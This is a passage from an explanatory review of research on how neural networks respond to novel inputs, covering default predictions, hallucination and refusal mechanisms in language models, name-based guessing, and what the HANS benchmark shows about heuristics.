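If $W\phi$ is small, the layer's output is mostly $b$. Suppose the farm classifier's final score is 2.2 plus whatever the photograph contributes. A score of 2.2 corresponds to a 90% probability of "cow". A clear cow adds 4, which raises the probability to 99.8%. A clear goat subtracts 6, which lowers it to about 2%. A photograph of a bicycle contains little that the weights respond to, so it might add only 0.2, which leaves the probability of "cow" at about 92%. These numbers are invented, but Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks.

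The researchers rotated handwritten digits and added noise to small photographs, then followed the signal through the layers. The more they altered the images, the smaller the weighted signal $W\phi$ became in the later layers. One reason is that a trained weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions of signal, and less of the signal from an altered image lay along them. The researchers also calculated what the network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero. The output was close to the optimal constant, so the biases encoded the default. They found similar patterns in a larger network trained on ImageNet.

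The bias therefore works much as grass did for the tapir. It is active on every input, but familiar inputs usually outweigh it.

Kang and colleagues prove part of this for idealised networks. The proof assumes two labels, no biases, training in infinitely small steps, and a deep, wide network that fits every training example. Under these assumptions, training leaves each layer responding to almost a single direction of signal. If an input's signal lies outside that direction at any layer, the final output is small. The researchers hypothesise that the signals of novel inputs do lie outside it, and their measurements support this, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

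They then add one bias at the output and label the two classes $+1$ and $-1$. The bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples that the network classifies with the smallest margin. If 90 of 100 such examples are cows, the bias favours "cow". If 50 are cows and 50 are goats, the bias is zero, even if 90% of all the training photographs show cows. So the theory predicts the optimal constant only if the smallest-margin examples have about the same mix of labels as the rest.

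### Novel inputs that don't produce the default

The networks' outputs moved away from the constant on some novel inputs. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, the internal signals grew larger and the outputs were further from the constant than for ordinary digits. The alterations probably pushed the signal towards the directions that the weights respond to.

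The age-estimating networks are a more relevant exception. Their outputs approached the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but not when they added impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels. Instead, the networks predicted higher ages as the noise increased. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, this surface cue determined the output on these novel images because the noise made their texture so uneven. Kang and colleagues didn't test how much the cue matters on unaltered faces, so this could be ordinary shortcut learning.

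Unrecognisable inputs don't always lead to the default, even when an image is almost empty. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started with a black image and changed one randomly chosen pixel at a time, keeping only changes that raised a classifier's confidence in a chosen ImageNet label. After up to 50,000 tries per label, the images looked meaningless to people. Yet ResNet-50, a convolutional network, gave the chosen label a median confidence of 98.0% with about 1.3% of the pixels changed, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, gave it 99.6% with 3.6% changed. Retraining the classifiers with such images as an extra class slowed the search but didn't stop it. Because the search looked specifically for exceptions to the default, we can learn little from it about how common they are among ordinary novel images.

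A model's answer also depends on the number of input values and the range of possible outputs. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compute $x^2$ for values of $x$ between −3 and 3. At $x = 200$ the network gave about 1,100, which is far from both the right answer, 40,000, and the optimal constant, about 3, which is the average of $x^2$ over the training range. The network had continued roughly in a straight line from the edge of its training data.

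Rocha and colleagues accept Kang and colleagues' finding for networks with many inputs and bounded or normalised signals, but expect networks that predict unbounded numbers from a few inputs to diverge. The finding may not depend on normalisation, which rescales signals inside a network, because Kang and colleagues saw signals shrink similarly in image classifiers without it.

### Common words as a default

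Language models learn to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. They train on cross-entropy, so their optimal constant, the best single prediction to give for every input, assigns each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the predictions of Pythia 410M, a small language model, were closer to these frequencies when the model was less certain.

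Stolfo and colleagues identified two kinds of neuron that affect a model's confidence. One kind, *entropy neurons*, makes the model less confident without favouring particular words. These neurons add to the size of the internal signal in directions that barely affect any word's score. The final normalisation step then scales down the whole signal, including the part that determines the scores. For example, if two candidate words have scores of 4 and 0, the first has a probability of about 98%. Halving both scores lowers this to about 88%, though the first word is still the more likely. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including GPT-2 and Llama 2.

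Shrinking all the scores makes the probabilities more equal, but the optimal constant prediction gives "the" a far higher probability than "tapir". *Token frequency neurons* raise or lower each word's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, so they can move predictions towards or away from that constant.

The neuron that Stolfo and colleagues studied most closely moves predictions towards the word frequencies by suppressing common words and promoting rare ones. This is apparently because the rest of the model predicts common words even more often than they occur.

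These experiments used ordinary web text, so they show how models handle uncertainty rather than unfamiliar inputs. But they also show that a language model can have components dedicated to adjusting its default answer, whereas in the image classifiers the default seems to come from biases and a weak signal.

### Defaults learned from unfamiliar questions

When asked about an obscure person, a fine-tuned language model usually gives a fluent but possibly false answer of the kind it learned in fine-tuning, rather than a string of common words. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that fine-tuning examples about subjects the model doesn't know determine these answers.

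When a model already knows the relevant facts, fine-tuning can easily teach it to give the right answer. Otherwise the model has to learn each answer separately. It can reduce its loss more easily by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions have in common, and giving the best "blind guess" for that group:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \ell(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer, or the reward rule, for the $i$-th example. This is again the optimal constant, but calculated only from the unfamiliar examples. This fits earlier work. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarises that work as finding that, during fine-tuning, models may learn new facts more slowly than facts consistent with what they already know.

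Kang and colleagues tested the proposal on Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-weight model; newer models are more capable. One experiment used multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The researchers counted a question as unfamiliar if the model, before fine-tuning, gave the right option a probability below about 70%. This definition is broad because it includes questions the model would often get right, but they also tracked how answers changed as questions became steadily less familiar.

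They fine-tuned two versions of the model, each on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. For the first, the target answers were spread evenly over the four options. For the second, the targets for familiar questions were still spread evenly, but half of the targets for unfamiliar questions were B and half were C. Both versions favoured the right option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version's probabilities approached 25% for each option, while the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

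The second result helps show which examples set the default. The model moved towards the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions. If it had reverted to the average of all its fine-tuning answers, it would have given B and C 37.5% each, and A and D 12.5% each.

The researchers got a similar result with TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with short written answers. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the original model and called a question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then compared three ways of labelling the fine-tuning examples.

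| Labels in fine-tuning | Answers as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | Increasingly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | "I don't know" about as often for familiar as for unfamiliar questions |

The last version was a control that received as many "I don't know" labels as the second. It didn't learn to save that answer for unfamiliar questions, so the second version's behaviour depended on which questions had those labels rather than on how many there were.

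Unlike the image classifiers, which had no training examples like the sketches or blurred faces, the language model was fine-tuned on many unfamiliar questions with target answers. The test questions came from the same source, so although their subjects were unfamiliar, the model had learned how to respond when it didn't know the answer. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model its default response, which was not just what remained when the input had little effect.

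### When guessing beats abstaining

Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. A model that knows nothing about a question with four options has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, so its average reward for guessing is

$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

When a question is unfamiliar, guessing is better than abstaining if a wrong answer and an abstention both score −3, but abstaining is better if it scores 0. The researchers trained one model under each rule. As questions became less familiar, the first model guessed at random more often and the second abstained more often. Both still favoured the right answer on familiar questions.

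More generally, if the chance of being right is $q$, guessing earns $5q - 3$ on average. This is above zero only when $q$ is above 60%, so a model that earns 0 for abstaining should answer only above that threshold. If abstaining earns −3, the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. The same reasoning applies to TriviaQA, which has no options to choose from, so a blind guess is almost always wrong. There too, models abstained when abstaining earned 0 and guessed when it earned −3.

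Many tests used to compare language models tend to favour guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep making things up partly because most evaluations penalise uncertain answers. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a random guess among four options scores 0.25 points on average and abstaining scores zero. They recommend changing how existing tests score uncertain answers instead of adding separate tests for false statements.

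### Designing a cautious default

If we can predict a model's default answer, we can try to make it safe. Kang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with image classifiers that could abstain. A correct label earned +1, a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. They trained a network to predict the reward for each choice and took the choice with the highest prediction. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same one earns an average of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$. The best predictions that ignore the input are therefore −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to them will abstain.

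In tests on four datasets, this system abstained more often as the images became more novel. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, since abstaining was never the right answer in its training data. The two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting system's lead grew as the images became more novel. The researchers don't claim that it beats specialised methods for deciding when to abstain. The system also depends on the network reverting to the constant, so an image altered to mislead the network could still get a confident label.

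The later paper applies the idea to *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. A reward model also has to score claims about unfamiliar subjects. If most of the unfamiliar examples in its own training data have high scores, it will tend to give high scores to unfamiliar claims, including false ones, and so train the language model to make things up.

To avoid this, Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on answers generated by Llama 2 7B. The reward model was built from Llama 2 7B too, so the same subjects were unfamiliar to both. Llama 2's claims on those subjects were mostly false and got low scores, so the reward model learned to give low scores when it was uncertain. They compared it with a reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5, which could be correct on subjects unfamiliar to Llama 2.

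| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning with the GPT-3.5-based reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning with the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reinforcement-learning models produced similar numbers of true facts, but the one trained with the cautious reward model produced far fewer false ones. The cautious default may not fully explain the difference, because that reward model had also trained on text much like the text it later scored, which could itself have made it more accurate.

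### Refusals and inventions in newer models

Newer language models vary widely in their default answers to unfamiliar input. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 names and terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones. They checked that none appeared in a text collection of more than two trillion tokens, then asked models about them. An answer counted as a fabrication if it treated the invented name or term as real. Gemma 3 12B fabricated answers 73.3% of the time, compared with 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

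The models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low fabrication rate may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. The rate also varied with the wording of the question. Across the six models tested on the full collection, it averaged 16.2% for questions about whether something exists and 33.4% for questions about what it means. Defaults learned in fine-tuning could explain these differences, but Jung and Gonen didn't test this by varying the fine-tuning data. The newest proprietary models they included were from the Gemini 2.5 family, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

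Researchers have looked for the default inside models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified an internal signal in Gemma 2 2B that responds to unknown people and things. Strengthening this signal made the model refuse almost every question, even one about a well-known basketball player, and removing it greatly reduced refusals. The signal was present before the model was trained as an assistant, which suggests that this training linked the existing signal to refusals.

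*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a related account from 2025, in which a model refuses by default and suppresses the refusal when it recognises a subject. This account resembles the leftover hypothesis for FIRST-SYMBOL, except that developers deliberately train models to refuse. The Gemma experiment supports the suppression account only weakly, because strengthening the signal for known subjects reduced refusals only slightly.

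*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* examines a small model in which one internal feature produces the usual opening word of a refusal. Wrong answers seem to have no comparable single source, as a search through all 32,768 features found none. The features most associated with wrong answers tracked the topic, the phrasing of the question and the format of an attempted answer. So a model that doesn't know a fact may still base its answer on something in the question, such as what a person's name suggests about where they come from.

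## Do language models fall back on surface cues for facts they have not memorised?

A language model asked where the writer Astrid Lindgren was born will probably answer "Sweden". It may have memorised this, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. A model can't have memorised the birthplace of an invented person, so a confident answer has to come from some cue in the name or the question. A model that recalled facts about familiar people and used the name for everyone else would be using a heuristic only on novel inputs. Experiments show that models do guess from names, and that they process cue-based guesses differently from recalled facts. These experiments don't rule out that names also influence answers about familiar people.

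### Right answers that prove little

Researchers noticed early on that a model can sometimes guess an answer from a name. *E-BERT* (2019), by Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, examined BERT, an early language model, on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. People with Italian-sounding names often speak Italian, so a model can score well on questions about which language a person speaks without knowing anything about the person.

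To make the test stricter, the researchers asked BERT in which language "Jean" and "Marais" are common names. If BERT answered "French" for either, they deleted the question about which language Jean Marais spoke. This filter is cautious because it removes questions that BERT could have answered from the name, even though BERT may also have memorised some of those facts.

### Four ways to complete a sentence

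Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried to separate recalled facts from guesses. They gave three older models, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, unfinished sentences such as "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" and sorted the completions by three criteria.

The first is whether the model is completing a fact. Predicting a place name after "was born in" counts, but predicting "the" does not. The second is whether the model is confident, meaning the same answer is among its top three for at least five rewordings of the sentence. The third is whether the answer depends on a heuristic. To judge this, the researchers looked for surface cues and estimated whether the model had memorised the fact, using Wikipedia page views as a rough guide to how often the subject appeared in its training text.

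They had filters for three kinds of cue:

- The answer overlaps with the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell".
- The name suggests the answer. The filter detects this by asking the model in which country or city the name is common, and checking its top ten answers.
- The wording suggests the answer whoever the subject is. The filter detects this by replacing the name with "He" or "She".

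The criteria give four scenarios.

| Scenario | How the researchers chose examples | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences, cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Real but obscure subjects, with an answer that appears for only one wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects, with a consistent answer and one kind of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
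| Exact fact recall | Better-known real subjects, with a consistent, correct answer and no detected cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

The invented subjects matter most because the model can't have memorised facts about them. For questions about people, Saynova and colleagues generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 names each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese styles. They removed any that exactly matched an entry in Wikidata, a large public database. GPT-2 XL still gave thousands of consistent answers about invented people, places and organisations, and 8,352 of its completions met the conditions for heuristics recall.

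### Tracing an answer through the model

The researchers then used two methods to compare how the models produced these answers. A transformer keeps an internal state for each token of the prompt and updates it in every layer. Each layer has attention heads and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's state separately.

*Causal tracing* tests which states matter by running the model three times. The first run is normal. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually makes the original answer less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one state to its value from the first run. If $P$ is the probability of the original answer, the effect of that state is

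$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{|P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noised}}|}$$

Suppose the probability is 60% in the normal run, 10% with noise, and 40% after restoring one state. Restoring that state recovers 30 of the 50 lost percentage points, so its effect is 0.6.

*Attention knockout* breaks a connection instead of repairing one. The researchers stop the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, from reading the name's tokens, or other tokens, for several layers in a row (nine at a time in GPT-2 XL). They then measure how much the answer's probability falls.

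### Recalled facts and guesses look different inside

When the model recalled facts, causal tracing showed a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject, such as "Ong" in "Thomas Ong". This supports the conclusion of a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues that models retrieve stored facts there. For the invented subjects, no single state was decisive, and the researchers infer that the model produces these answers mainly in the MLPs at the last position of the prompt. Late layers at that position also mattered most for guesswork and ordinary text.

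Attention knockout in GPT-2 XL gave a similar contrast.

| Scenario | Largest fall in probability from blocking the subject | Largest fall from blocking other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | Little or none | Up to about 20% |

The last row is puzzling, because a guess from a name has to use the name. Part of the explanation is that many answers in the heuristics examples are suggested by the wording alone. When Saynova and colleagues separated the two kinds, blocking the subject raised the probability of answers suggested by the wording and slightly lowered that of answers suggested by the name. Information about the name may also reach the last position through layers outside the blocked window, or through other tokens. The researchers say they would need a deeper analysis to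 explain why the effects were so small. The results therefore mean only that a name-based guess doesn't depend on the same concentrated route as a recalled fact, not that it ignores the name.

### What a mixed sample hides

Causal tracing can give a misleading result if researchers average over all the answers. Saynova and colleagues combined 330 recalled facts, 340 cue-based answers and 330 guesses. The average reproduced the earlier pattern of a peak in the middle layers at the end of the subject, although 67% of the sample didn't support that conclusion when analysed separately. They suggest that recalled facts dominate the average because the model gives them higher probabilities. The peak was weaker when they weighted every example equally.

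They also checked the 1,209 items from the CounterFact benchmark that Meng and colleagues had used with GPT-2 XL. The model completes all of these correctly, so it is tempting to assume that it recalls them all. But the filters flagged 510 as open to heuristics: 335 because of the wording, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both. For 205 items about people, the researchers could test for name cues, and they found one in 175, or about 85%. (They give the share as 92.5%, which doesn't match their own counts.)

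GPT-2 XL may not have guessed those 510 answers. The name filter is generous, since a country counts if it is anywhere in the model's top ten, and a well-known French person usually has a French name. Saynova and colleagues also don't claim that the earlier result came from a mixture, and the recalled facts in their own data show the same peak even more clearly. They show that a correct answer is not enough to identify recall, and that the usual analysis can fail to distinguish recall from guessing.

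### Does the name still matter for known people?

The recalled facts are about real subjects with more than 1,000 page views on the researchers' measure, while the cue-based answers are about invented ones. Some of the contrast between the two sets may therefore come from whether the subject's name appeared in the model's training data, rather than from how the model reached its answer.

The filters also miss some cues. GPT-2 XL gave another 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects for which no filter found a cue. For example, it connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The researchers left these answers out, but some of the answers they counted as recalled facts could depend on similar cues.

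They also trained a small network to identify the scenario from the causal-tracing effects alone. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With GPT-2 XL, it misclassified 52 of 250 recalled facts as cue-based answers. Either the filters let some cue-based answers through or the internal patterns for the two scenarios overlap.

A bigger problem for our question is that the recalled set excludes every answer for which a filter found a cue. For example, a filter removes Astrid Lindgren if the model associates her name with Sweden. The experiment therefore can't show how a helpful name affects the answer when the model also remembers the fact. Models could use names as cues for people they know too, though memory would usually make the cue unnecessary.

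Testing models on people with misleading names would be more informative. If a model correctly names the birthplace of someone whose name suggests another country, the name didn't determine the answer, though it may still have made the right answer less likely. The effect of a name is harder to test than the effect of the first bracket in a string, because changing the name also prevents the model from recalling facts about the person.

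### Signals that a subject is known

A model that adds up evidence in the same way for everyone, as the farm classifier did, could still rely on memory for some people and on names for others. But some models have internal signals that track whether they recognise a subject, and experimenters have changed the models' answers by changing these signals.

*Do I Know This Entity?* describes how its researchers found the signals in Gemma 2. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. For each feature, they computed

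$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

where $f$ is the share of unknown or known subjects on which the feature is active. The best feature scored well on all four kinds of subject. It responded to "Michael Joordan", while a matching feature for known subjects responded to "Michael Jordan".

Strengthening the unknown-subject signal produced refusals, as the previous section described. It also weakened the model's attention to the subject's name, even for known subjects. The largest effects were in attention heads that normally carry facts about the subject to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the known-subject signal increased attention to the name. So recognition seems to help control whether the model looks up stored facts.

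This could explain why memory has less influence on answers about unknown people, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the name instead. The labels are also imperfect for this purpose because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model can guess some facts about a subject it doesn't know, and a revealing name would help it guess.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. These features seem to be active by default whenever the model acts as an assistant. Features for known subjects and known answers suppress them, which lets the model answer. They tested this account by changing the features directly. The first row below describes a similar test on Gemma.

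| Model and question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, on the non-existent player Wilson Brown | Strengthen the known-subject signal | Invented an answer instead of refusing |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the sport of the unknown Michael Batkin | Strengthen the known-answer features | Named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the sport of Michael Jordan | Suppress the known-answer features | Sometimes gave words such as "Underspecified" |
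| Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the sport of Michael Jordan | Strengthen the unknown-name features | Did not refuse |

The last result surprised Lindsey and colleagues, since the account predicts a refusal. The other changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The Gemma changes were also large, at around twice the typical size of the model's internal state. Both experiments show that recognition signals can affect whether a model answers, but they provide less evidence about how it chooses an answer when it doesn't know one. A name like Michael Batkin also gives little hint about a sport.

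These signals also respond to things other than familiarity. A 2025 research note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that an "I don't know" feature became more active when a model played a child, even though the model could normally answer the question.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

A model may recognise a person's name without having memorised the fact in question. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues found that some of the known-answer features were weakly active. When they strongly suppressed these features, the model eventually refused to answer. In its original answer, the model had apparently recognised Karpathy's name and guessed a paper from his field. Such a guess is still a heuristic, but it relies on facts about the person instead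 of the sound of his name.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines factual mistakes in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, for example, because the two often appear together in text. The researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a mistake an *associated hallucination* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 made 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 other mistakes.

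Inside the model, associated hallucinations looked much like recalled facts. Detectors for wrong answers scored 0.48 to 0.69 on them and 0.86 to 0.93 on the other mistakes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training a model to refuse also worked less well on them, with a refusal rate of 33%, compared with 82% for the others.

Some of the similarity results from the researchers' use of attention blocking to define the groups, but corrupting the internal states directly gave the same contrast. The definition also doesn't distinguish an association with Obama himself from one with the sound of his name, since both would make the answer depend on the name's tokens. The results do show that an answer can depend heavily on the subject, as a recalled fact does, and still be wrong.

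These mistakes were more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of all answers about the most popular group and 1% of those about the least popular. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were mistakes of the other kind. So the models used unreliable associations even for subjects they knew well, not only when they lacked a memorised fact.

A clear internal sign of unfamiliarity also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. Measures of how concentrated the models' internal activity was before they began to answer separated famous names from invented ones with scores of 0.95 to 1.00 on the same scale. They separated famous names from real but obscure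 ones about as well, so the models weren't just reacting to odd-looking names.

Yet out of 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people, Brzezinka counted only two refusals and one hedged answer. Recognition was also a poor predictor of accuracy. The familiarity signal was already near its ceiling in the smallest model, but under the strictest marking that model answered reliably about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest model about 19. Brzezinka didn't intervene on the signal, so we can't tell whether it affects the answers. The contrast with Gemma is what we would expect if fine-tuning determines whether a model refuses or guesses when asked about unfamiliar subjects.

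### When a surname is a good guess

Most of these experiments use the associations already present in ordinary text, but Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled how strongly a surname predicts an attribute. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and trained small language models on texts describing half of them. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the researchers chose it at random.

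If there are $K$ equally likely values, a guess from the surname is right with probability

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and 100 possible cities, 90.1% of people follow the surname rule. A model could then learn the rule and memorise the exceptions, much as an image classifier can memorise cows that aren't on grass.

The researchers also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about people they hadn't seen, then tested them on other new people with the same mix of names. The stronger the link between surnames and attributes, the less often the models refused to answer. Larger models, up to a billion weights, did no better. Accuracy on people in the training data also fell as the link grew stronger. The models may have applied the surname rule to these people, or learned to refuse questions about them too.

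Wang and colleagues looked for a similar effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models, using real factual questions. They couldn't control the training data, so they measured how often Wikipedia articles mention the subjects of the question and the answer together. If $A$ is the set of articles that mention the first and $B$ the set that mention the second, the measure is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

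As $J$ rose, the models became more confident and gave the same answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. This is evidence that strong associations can produce confident mistakes in much larger models, though the newest of these models dates from 2025. It is weaker evidence about names, because two subjects can often appear together for reasons unrelated to how their names sound.

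## What can such behaviour tell us about what a model has learned?

A language model may guess an unfamiliar person's birthplace from their name but recall the birthplace of someone famous. Anyone who tested it only on unfamiliar people could easily conclude that it always guesses from names. Similarly, when a model fails on specially built inputs, researchers often infer that it relies on a heuristic in general. They also use mechanisms found on familiar inputs to predict what the model will do on novel ones. Both inferences assume that the model processes familiar and novel inputs in the same way.

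### From a failed test to a heuristic

The best-known diagnostic test of this kind is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). It tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis (makes it certain), contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers suspected that models answer "entailment" by using one of three heuristics.

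| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis | Premise and hypothesis where this is wrong |
|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." |

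HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, and tested them on HANS. The best of them, BERT, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four models were almost always right when the answer was "entailment". When it wasn't, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the HANS pairs, so the intended answers seem sound.

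McCoy and colleagues said their HANS results suggest that the models "have indeed adopted these heuristics". *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) likewise takes a poor HANS score as a sign that a model "is likely using these heuristics to solve the NLI task".

That conclusion needs four assumptions:

1. The heuristic and the correct rule give different answers on the test pairs.
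2. The model gives the heuristic's answers.
3. No other plausible rule would give the same answers.
4. The model decides familiar pairs in the same way as the test pairs.

HANS includes pairs for which the heuristic and the correct rule give different answers, and the scores show that the models mostly gave the heuristic's answer. But other rules may also fit these scores. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any pair of short, simple sentences would get the same scores as one that checked for word overlap. Pairs with a new word in the hypothesis, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the lawyer", would help distinguish these rules.

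BERT also didn't follow lexical overlap uniformly. It was right 39% of the time on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It was never right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

If a heuristic determines a model's answers only on novel inputs, it is wrong to assume that the model decides familiar inputs the same way. Someone who applied the HANS reasoning to the FIRST-SYMBOL networks would correctly find that they judge the novel strings by their first bracket. But it would be wrong to conclude that they judge all strings this way, because they are far too accurate on familiar strings.

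### What HANS leaves open about familiar sentences

Accuracy on familiar data settled the question for the bracket networks, but it can't for BERT. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training set where lexical overlap gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one, together only 0.6% of the set. A model that followed the heuristic on all of them would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, far less than BERT's error rate of about 16% on MNLI's test pairs. BERT may therefore use the heuristic wherever it applies, which would be ordinary shortcut learning, or only on sentences like those in HANS.

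By the same counts, the strict form of the heuristic applies to fewer than 1% of the training pairs, so it can't be the main source of BERT's 84% accuracy. A looser version, in which more overlap makes the model more likely to predict "entailment", could affect many more pairs, but HANS doesn't test for it.

One way to find out is to score a model on familiar pairs where the heuristic fails. The training set has only 261 of these, and 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get those 133 right with a second heuristic that treats a missing negation as a contradiction.

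Researchers can also change the cue in familiar sentences. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier test by Naik and colleagues, who added "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses. This reduces the overlap without changing the right answer, and the test also produced evidence of an overlap heuristic. It is closer to evidence about familiar inputs than HANS is, though few ordinary sentences end that way.

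A model's design sometimes shows whether its failure on unfamiliar inputs extends to familiar ones. DA, one of the four models, ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge". It fails on such pairs in HANS, and it must also fail on them in familiar sentences. BERT has access to word order, so the same argument doesn't apply to it.

Retraining gives only indirect evidence of whether a model uses a heuristic on familiar inputs. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. So BERT didn't need the heuristic to get its original MNLI score, but it may have been using it anyway. BERT also did well on some templates that the researchers had left out of the added data, but it scored 0% on passive sentences where the answer was "entailment",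 probably because the added data contained many passives where it wasn't. They conclude that a retrained model may still fall back on heuristics for cases its new data don't cover.

A good score on pairs where a heuristic fails is also ambiguous. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compared many models and found that those that avoided the constituent heuristic tended to do worse on familiar data. The paper conjectures that these models had failed to learn syntax. For all three heuristics, models that did better on pairs where the heuristic fails did worse on pairs where it works, as we would expect if some models answered "entailment" less often.

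HANS scores also vary by chance. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that copies of BERT with similar MNLI scores got between 5% and 55% on pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. A HANS result for one trained copy of a model therefore may not hold for another.

Recent scores are still low. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinarily trained BERT models averaged 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the pairs where the three heuristics fail. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports 39.2% for a LLaMA model and 45.1% for a Qwen model, both fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI. Scores like these fit neither a model that uses the correct rule nor one that always follows a heuristic. We would need results for each template to say more about what the models learned.

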